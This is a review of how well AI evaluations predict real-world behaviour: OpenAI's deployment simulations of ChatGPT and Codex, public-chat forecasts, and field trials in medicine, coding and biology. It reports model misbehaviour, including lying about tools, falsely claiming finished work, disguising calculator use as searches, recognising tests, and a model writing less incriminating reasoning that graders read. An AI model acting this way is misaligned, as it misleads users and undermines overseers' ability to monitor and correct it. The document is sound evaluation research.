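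*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to separate cues in the task from cues in the environment. The institute summarised real tasks from its staff's use of the coding agent Claude Code and ran them in its testing software. Because the work is the same, any extra suspicion of a test must come from the software or the summarising. Suspicion caused by the task itself is less of a problem if the same tasks are equally common in deployment, where they would also arouse it (the case t = d in the invented example).

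Testers can also measure realism by comparing test transcripts with real ones. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its tests from real sessions and asks a judge model which transcript in each pair is more realistic. The comparison set of 30 real sessions includes 10 with misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not identify the test transcript. If the judge chose the test transcript half the time, it would be doing no better than chance. The model under test might still notice something that the judge missed, so Vishwarupe and colleagues treat such a result as only weak evidence that a test is free of cues.

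## Forecasts made before release and checked against real use

A developer that has already released a model can use its users' conversations as very realistic test material. Before releasing the next model, it can replay those conversations with the new model, count how often that model misbehaves, and later compare the count with what happens in real use. OpenAI's researchers call this deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT. Their study measures predictive validity directly, because it checks each forecast against a later outcome.

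### How a deployment simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
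4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the AI grader that will count each kind, and takes the rate in the simulated responses as its forecast.
5. After release, the same grader with the same instructions counts the same behaviours in real conversations.

Suppose a user asked the old model three questions about a tax form and the sample contains the second. The new model receives the first question and the old model's answer, then answers the second question. The simulation ends with this response, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

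The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from that of GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours the study tracked, eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results, but they also include statements by the model that it is being tested. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the responses, simulated and real.

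The main results concern forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because GPT-5 had no predecessor in the data. The researchers analysed the three earlier models after release, so only the GPT-5.4 predictions were forecasts in the ordinary sense. The team registered its first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published scores use the April predictions. Nobody could have fitted these to the results, but a company deciding in March whether to release the model would not have had them.

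### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This is a demanding comparison because OpenAI uses these prompts in its system cards and release decisions, as its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) confirms.

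In 13 of the 27 comparable cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

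Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concern extremist content. No model produced extremist content in response to these prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, but the rate in real use did change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. A test on which every model scores perfectly can't predict changes, so this is a weakness of the challenging prompts, but this one category accounts for much of the gap in accuracy between the two methods. The real rates of extremist content were also very low. For GPT-5.1, the rate was 2 per 100,000 responses, or about four cases in a sample of 200,000.

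### Predicting the rate

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

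However, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would occur at the same rate as in real use of the previous model, GPT-5.2. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for seven of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
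| Claiming to have finished work it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulated forecasts can correlate strongly with the outcome without improving on the old rates because some behaviours are always far more common than others. False claims about finished work are dozens of times as common as extremist content in both models. Any forecast that gets this broad order right will correlate strongly with the outcome, and the old rates get it right too. Over all 20 behaviours, the published GPT-5.4 rates correlate at about 0.88 with the simulated forecasts and about 0.87 with the GPT-5.2 rates. A figure like 0.91 therefore mostly shows that the simulation separates common behaviours from rare ones,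 which the developer could already do with the old rates.

A forecast is more useful if it predicts how the new model will differ. The simulation's best result was on lying about tools, which became three times as common. It predicted the new rate almost exactly, while the baseline was wrong by a factor of 3.2. The simulation's worst result was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

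To compare the methods formally, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty. If p is the forecast rate and θ the rate in the real sample, the penalty is

−[θ log p + (1 − θ) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p = θ. They then averaged the penalties over the 20 behaviours. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of them but a slightly higher average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two thirds of the time.

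This score gives most weight to common behaviours. The forecast for untrue facts was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the one for extremism by a factor of 3.5, yet the first error affected the score about 40 times as much. Without untrue facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The p-value therefore shows only that these 20 behaviours provide no evidence that the simulation is better, not that the two methods are equally good.

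The result is also fragile. The p-value was 0.64 with the March predictions and 0.20 with the April ones. The team then found that it had entered the GPT-5.2 rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this improved the baseline and raised the p-value to 0.66. A similar correction weakened the simulation's lead over the challenging prompts on disallowed content. The final p-value for that comparison is 0.047, but the team does not count it as confirmation because it made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

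Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is most valuable when behaviour changes. Its forecast was more accurate than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the other nine. Grouping the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group. The developer also can't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

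The simulation did poorly on stable behaviours partly because it has a bias of its own. It underestimated harassment for both models, giving 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. A developer could use the simulation only to estimate the relative change between models and apply that to the old model's known rate, which would give 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54. This is much closer to 63.4 than the original forecast, but it still predicts a small decrease when the real rate rose. The correction assumes that the bias affects both models equally.

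### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users' conversations change after release. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own users' conversations, which they could do only after release. Any difference between this result and the real GPT-5.4 rate comes from the environment, while any difference from the original forecast comes from the change in conversations.

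Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 responses in real use. The simulation gives 20 on GPT-5.4's conversations and 30 on GPT-5.2's. The simulated environment makes the result too low by a factor of 2, and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.5. The forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of only 1.33 because the two errors partly cancel.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the simulated responses worked differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, forecasts from the repaired system should be much better, but this still needs to be tested.

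Changes in the conversations caused smaller errors, which more recent data might reduce. The researchers had sampled from a long period to even out seasonal effects. They later found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions, which OpenAI updates between releases. A change in the real rate after a release is therefore not always due to the new model.

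### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

The simulation can also reveal problems that the developer has not thought to look for. Calculator hacking, the only important new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, first appeared with GPT-5.1. When they later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, they found calculator hacking, even though the GPT-5 conversations they used for the simulation did not show it.

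This one success is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer behaviours, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses, and an audit of the real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes that the audit notices every new kind that appears at least ten times among 700,000 responses.

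### Can the model tell?

Replaying real conversations also removes most of the cues that identify a test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

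The model flagged traditional tests about 94 percentage points more often than real conversations, but flagged simulated and real conversations about equally often. So even if a model behaved much better under observation, that could have distorted the simulation's forecast only slightly.

The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen, which they call metagaming. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests. Explicit statements about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of those samples. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

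These results come from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations that users had with it. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier answers, and the new model might detect that they are not its own.

### Simulating tools for agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. The developer also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems.

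Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of past tool calls with their results, and it had read-only access to network services. For example, if the new model ran a command from the original session, the simulator could return the original result, including a failed connection. The researchers consider such failures important because unexpected ones often lead to misbehaviour.

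To measure realism, the researchers gave a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the discriminator's instructions as well as the simulator's over eight rounds, so the simulator was not tested against a fixed discriminator. Still, a different discriminator might detect differences that this one missed.

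Realistic tool results don't guarantee accurate forecasts. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions, which suggests the simulated environment added little error. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they did not check this forecast against GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

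OpenAI has since used the method on a much more capable model. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. This result compares two models and does not check a forecast against real use. OpenAI also warns that its internal traffic differs from outside customers' traffic.

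The 53% is also uncertain because the graders judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the reduction could therefore come from graders missing misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues had listed this dependence on readable reasoning as a limit of their method.

### Using public conversations

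Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer the last user message in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these answers were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

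*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. As with private data, much of such a correlation can come from some behaviours always being more common than others. A better measure is whether forecasts from WildChat rank the five models correctly on each behaviour separately. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the public data does contain information about differences between models.

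Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error on misaligned behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for hidden uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

WildChat is weakest on behaviours involving tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on six such behaviours were about 37 times as large as on the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6-fold, because those six make up most of the misaligned behaviours in that average. The two figures must come from different calculations, so the exact gap is unclear.

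Unlike private data, public data lets anyone compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected responses from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag apparent misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

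This agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests, while Petri tests for behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. Models that are reliable in everyday use may also behave well when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend mainly on ordinary faults such as invented facts. The post does not establish which explanation is correct. Its judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Repeating the ranking with OpenAI's o3 as judge gave almost the same order, but this could not rule out such a bias.

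An outside group can therefore carry out the first four steps and publish a forecast on its own, but it needs the developer's help for the fifth, because only the developer can count what happened in private conversations.

### How far the results apply

OpenAI designed the method, chose the behaviours, ran the graders and held the data. Registering the predictions in advance prevented some kinds of bias, and the paper reports results and corrections that count against the method. But nobody outside the company can use the conversations to recalculate how often the behaviours occurred in real use.

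Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but any misbehaviour the grader misses is missing from both counts. Strictly, the study measures how well the simulation predicts the grader's judgements after release.

The ChatGPT results exclude business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not allow their data to be used for improving models. Some of these people may ask for very different things. All the models belong to one family and came out within about seven months. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made the old rates hard to beat as predictions. If the models differed more, the old rates would probably be less accurate, but people could also use the new model differently, which would make the simulation less accurate too.

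OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, and for uses that a new model makes possible, it still relies on deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

Forecasts can also change the outcome. OpenAI has used the simulations to decide what to fix before a release. If a forecast of frequent lying leads the company to retrain the model, and the released model then rarely lies, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. A fair record of accuracy has to match each forecast with the version of the model it describes.

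Other laboratories have the data to repeat the study on their own models, and Williams and colleagues encourage them to measure how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour. Replications would show whether the results depend on OpenAI's users, graders or training methods. They would be most informative if each laboratory finalised its forecasts before release and reported the old rates as a baseline.

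### Simulated people instead of recorded ones

When no earlier conversations exist, a developer can simulate the users. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates participants to test AI systems that interview people for market research or social science. Each participant is a language model with a short biography, 200 invented memories, and a low, medium or high setting for each of six traits, such as how much it talks and how willing it is to reveal sensitive information. When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and the language model uses them to answer.

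The researchers then recruited 450 people and ran 15 real studies, one for each combination of five AI interviewers and three topics. They compared the average scores from each study with those from its simulated version. Across 12 measures, the mean correlation was 0.86. Ten measures had correlations of at least 0.74, including how much relevant information the interviewer obtained and how often it asked leading questions. The correlations were lower for participants' overall experience (0.67) and comfort (0.60), and the simulation underestimated both scores.

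Transcripts suggest one reason for the weaker results. Simulated participants who disliked a question tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on. But real participants often didn't object, answered more questions on the subject, and complained only in the survey afterwards. Interviewers who repeated themselves annoyed both groups in much the same way.

These were not quite forecasts because, although the design was final before the comparison, Ivey and colleagues set the mix of traits among simulated participants from surveys of the people in the real studies. A developer with a new topic would have to guess this mix. All five interviewers used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the study shows that the simulation can compare interviewer designs, but not that it can compare models. As in OpenAI's study, one AI judge scored most measures in both settings.

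### Predicting one test from another

Most agent developers have neither recorded conversations nor hundreds of participants, so they rely on benchmarks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that a leaderboard should report how well its rankings hold on new tasks. They cite a competition in which 149 teams built agents to manage industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on a public set of tasks, and the organisers also tested entries on a hidden set. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, so public rank was almost no help in predicting hidden rank. With so few teams, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

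They propose three tests of increasing difficulty. An organiser can hold back a random part of the benchmark, rank agents on one type of machine and check the ranking on another, or reword the tasks and add irrelevant details. They also suggest a score for each agent,

αY − βσ − γI,

where Y is its average result, σ measures how much its rank changes across the three tests, and I is the spread of its results on individual tasks. The weights α, β and γ are still open, and the paper reports no new experiment.

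The score differs from predictive validity, which is a correlation between rankings. That correlation describes a test, so it can't be used to rank agents directly, whereas the formula rewards agents that perform consistently. Rewarding consistency may be sensible, but the new tasks in all three tests are benchmark tasks too, so an agent can be consistent on every version of a benchmark and still fail at work. Patel and colleagues commit to calling their position refuted if controlled experiments fail to meet conditions they set in advance, such as a rank correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.

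Another approach predicts performance from an AI system's underlying abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, rated benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much they demand of 18 abilities, such as working memory. They estimated six systems' levels on each ability from the questions each system got right, and asked 410 employees which abilities matter most in their work. Under this approach, a system suits a task if it is strong in the abilities that matter for that task.

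The employees rated how important abilities such as working memory are to their job, but not how much of each the job requires. The method can therefore show that one system suits the job better than another, but not that either is good enough. Prunty and colleagues checked their estimates on artificial agents with known abilities, which tests the profiles but not the forecasts about work. They recommend using the method to choose what to try in a pilot, not to replace the pilot.

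*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post by Chan for the AI policy institute GovAI, proposes "prediction evaluations", which test how well developers can predict what their models will do. A regulator would take a developer's test results, write a more varied set of tests for the same kind of task, and describe them in detail. The developer would then predict whether the model will succeed at each, without being able to run the tests. If these yes-or-no predictions were right only about half the time, the regulator would have reason to doubt the developer's claims about how the model will behave after release, and could ask for more testing or stricter monitoring.

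This can happen before anybody uses the model, which is its main advantage over waiting for real outcomes. But it assumes that a developer who can predict the results of further tests can also predict real use. OpenAI's findings give some reason to doubt this, since results on its challenging prompts and in its real traffic often moved in different directions. Chan raises the more practical objection that the regulator could run the additional tests without asking for predictions.

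The scoring rule would also affect what developers say. Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, but a regulator that punished only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate every risk. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, and comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. If the control group predicts equally well, the developer's tests have not improved its forecasts.

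## Field trials and observation of systems in use

A developer can predict a model's answers accurately and still not know what people will achieve with them. A field trial measures this by giving some people the AI system and others their usual tools, then comparing the results. In a randomised trial, people are assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups differ on average only in their access to the system. If their results differ by more than luck can explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the system. Several research teams have run such trials with models that already had benchmark scores for similar work.

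### Medical advice for the public

According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, models such as GPT-4o achieve near-perfect results in tests of medical knowledge and pass the US medical licensing exam. Health authorities are therefore considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this use in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The models' success in exams did not carry over to conversations with ordinary people seeking advice.

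An exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical vocabulary and the examiner marks the model's own answer, but a patient using a model has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the reply and act on it. According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the trial, the researchers read the conversations in 30 cases. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong answers. Thirty cases are enough to identify both problems but too few to show how much each contributed to the trial's results.

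An invented example shows how such losses add up. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice for 90% of complete descriptions and 50% of incomplete ones, and only 40% of users describe their symptoms completely. It then gives the right advice 66% of the time. If users follow good advice 80% of the time and otherwise make the wrong choice, about 53% end up doing the right thing. If 55% of people with an ordinary search engine do the right thing, users do slightly worse with the chatbot, even though it would score 90% on a test with complete descriptions.

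Bean and Payne's team concluded that current models are not ready for direct patient care, because human users introduce problems that neither benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted. Other tests that use language models in place of users may miss such problems too. In the interview study by Ivey and colleagues, simulated participants objected to unwelcome questions more readily than real people did. A simulated patient might likewise describe its symptoms more fully than a real one.

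### Experienced programmers

Field trials in software can be compared with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects. The model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. In early 2025 the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of these issues on their own, which suggests that they should have saved programmers a good deal of time.

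Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and asked them to list tasks they wanted to do anyway. A simulated coin flip decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Those who used it mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

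S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time without AI] − 1,

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the result by splitting the work into smaller pieces or producing longer code, as it can in studies that count patches or lines.

Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The slowdown was 34% before correcting for task difficulty, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates.

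Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. AI slowed the developers down, but even after the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%. A company that judged its tools by asking staff whether they worked faster could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

A model can resolve half of all issues and still slow a developer down. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI. With AI, the developer spends 15 minutes giving instructions and waiting, and 20 minutes checking the result. If the result is good, the task takes 35 minutes. If it's useless, the developer starts again without AI, and the task takes 95 minutes. If half the results are good, the average is 65 minutes, about 8% longer than without AI. If checking took 10 minutes instead of 20, the average would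 fall to 55 minutes.

SWE-bench Verified measures how often an AI succeeds, but not how long people take to check its work or how fast they would have done the task themselves. Both seem to have mattered in the trial. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They already knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues also point to the size of the projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They caution that people working on small new projects or on unfamiliar code might well save time.

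### When participants refuse to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers than before did not want to work without AI and declined to take part. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

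The developers who did take part were also selective about which tasks they submitted. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so the true saving is 24%. If the developer submits only the first eight, even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of 10%.

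Randomisation can't correct for bias in which tasks developers choose, because it happens after they have chosen them. One participant also finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their reported hours hard to interpret. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and more than the new estimates suggest, but that its data are very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

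Other designs have their own weaknesses. A trial could assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which would prevent them from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, but this would make the trial somewhat less realistic. METR expects the selection problem to grow as the tools improve, since the people and tasks that benefit most from AI will be the first to drop out.

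### Code that passes the tests but fails review

The maintainers of a software project decide which proposed changes, or pull requests (PRs), to accept, and they demand more than working code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

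The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. This time they accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect individual taste or the artificial setting. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If a model passes the automated tests on 60% of issues and maintainers accept its patches on 24%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 24/0.68, or about 35%. This reduces the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate from 36 percentage points to 25.

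The gap averaged 35 points across the five models before the adjustment and 24 points after it. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough. The adjustment assumes that the reviewers were too strict with AI patches in the same proportion as with human ones. If that assumption is wrong, the true gap could be larger or smaller, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

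Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The benchmark's score therefore has a construct validity problem as a measure of the share of issues a model can resolve to a project's standard. The tests seem to reject valid solutions less often than they accept inadequate ones. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid solution.

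The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after the first review. METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems, so the result measures one way of using the models, not the limit of their ability. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial could make such corrections themselves, but this took time.

Benchmark scores might still track progress accurately if the gap between them and maintainers' acceptance stayed constant. In METR's data, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance (standard error 5.5). For models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). Five models are too few to establish whether the gap is growing.

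### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers use biology benchmarks to judge whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such ability helps novices with physical laboratory work.

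Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

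Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict these rates. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
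| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated how well the novices in both groups would do, and the virologists overestimated the most. Some of their error therefore came from underestimating how hard the work was, rather than from trusting the models too much.

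The trial had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%.

Participants' partial progress suggests that the models helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

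Unlike this trial, the virology benchmark does not test whether a novice can ask a useful question or spot a wrong answer, because experts wrote its questions. In the trial's DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The benchmark also leaves out hands-on skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique.

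In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest, and let some of them use models of the same generation. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Such models can therefore help novices a great deal when the whole task is on a screen, which suggests that the physical work is a main reason for the small effect in the laboratory.

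Part of the shortfall also came from the users, because the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. But the two studies had different participants, tasks and measures of success, so nobody can calculate from them how much came from the users and how much from the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, ten of whom alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order.

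A trial also only approximates real use. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although heavier users were not noticeably more successful. A determined person with more time might learn to get better help, so the team warns against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

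The models were also old by the time the results came out. A commentary by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026) notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, and that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and release. It proposes about two large trials a year to validate the cheaper benchmarks that developers can run on every model. At $1.9 million, the trial cost less than LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark ($2.9 million). Such a schedule would help only if the relation between benchmark and laboratory results stayed roughly the same between trials, which two or three trials could begin to show.

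### The sepsis model and its successor

Researchers can also learn from records of ordinary use after a system is released. For example, an early model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In 2021 Wong and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63.

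*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes why such a model can look better than it is. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and antibiotics, the orders enter the patient's record. A model that reads the record can then raise its risk estimate because of them. The prediction may be correct, but it comes too late to alert the doctor.

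| Version and predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| Early model, developer's figure | 0.76–0.83 |
| Early model, 2021 external check | 0.63 |
| Early model, before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Early model, before the first sign that staff were planning treatment | 0.47 |
| Updated model, without a cut-off at the first relevant order | 0.82–0.92 |
| Updated model, before the first relevant order | 0.80–0.90 |

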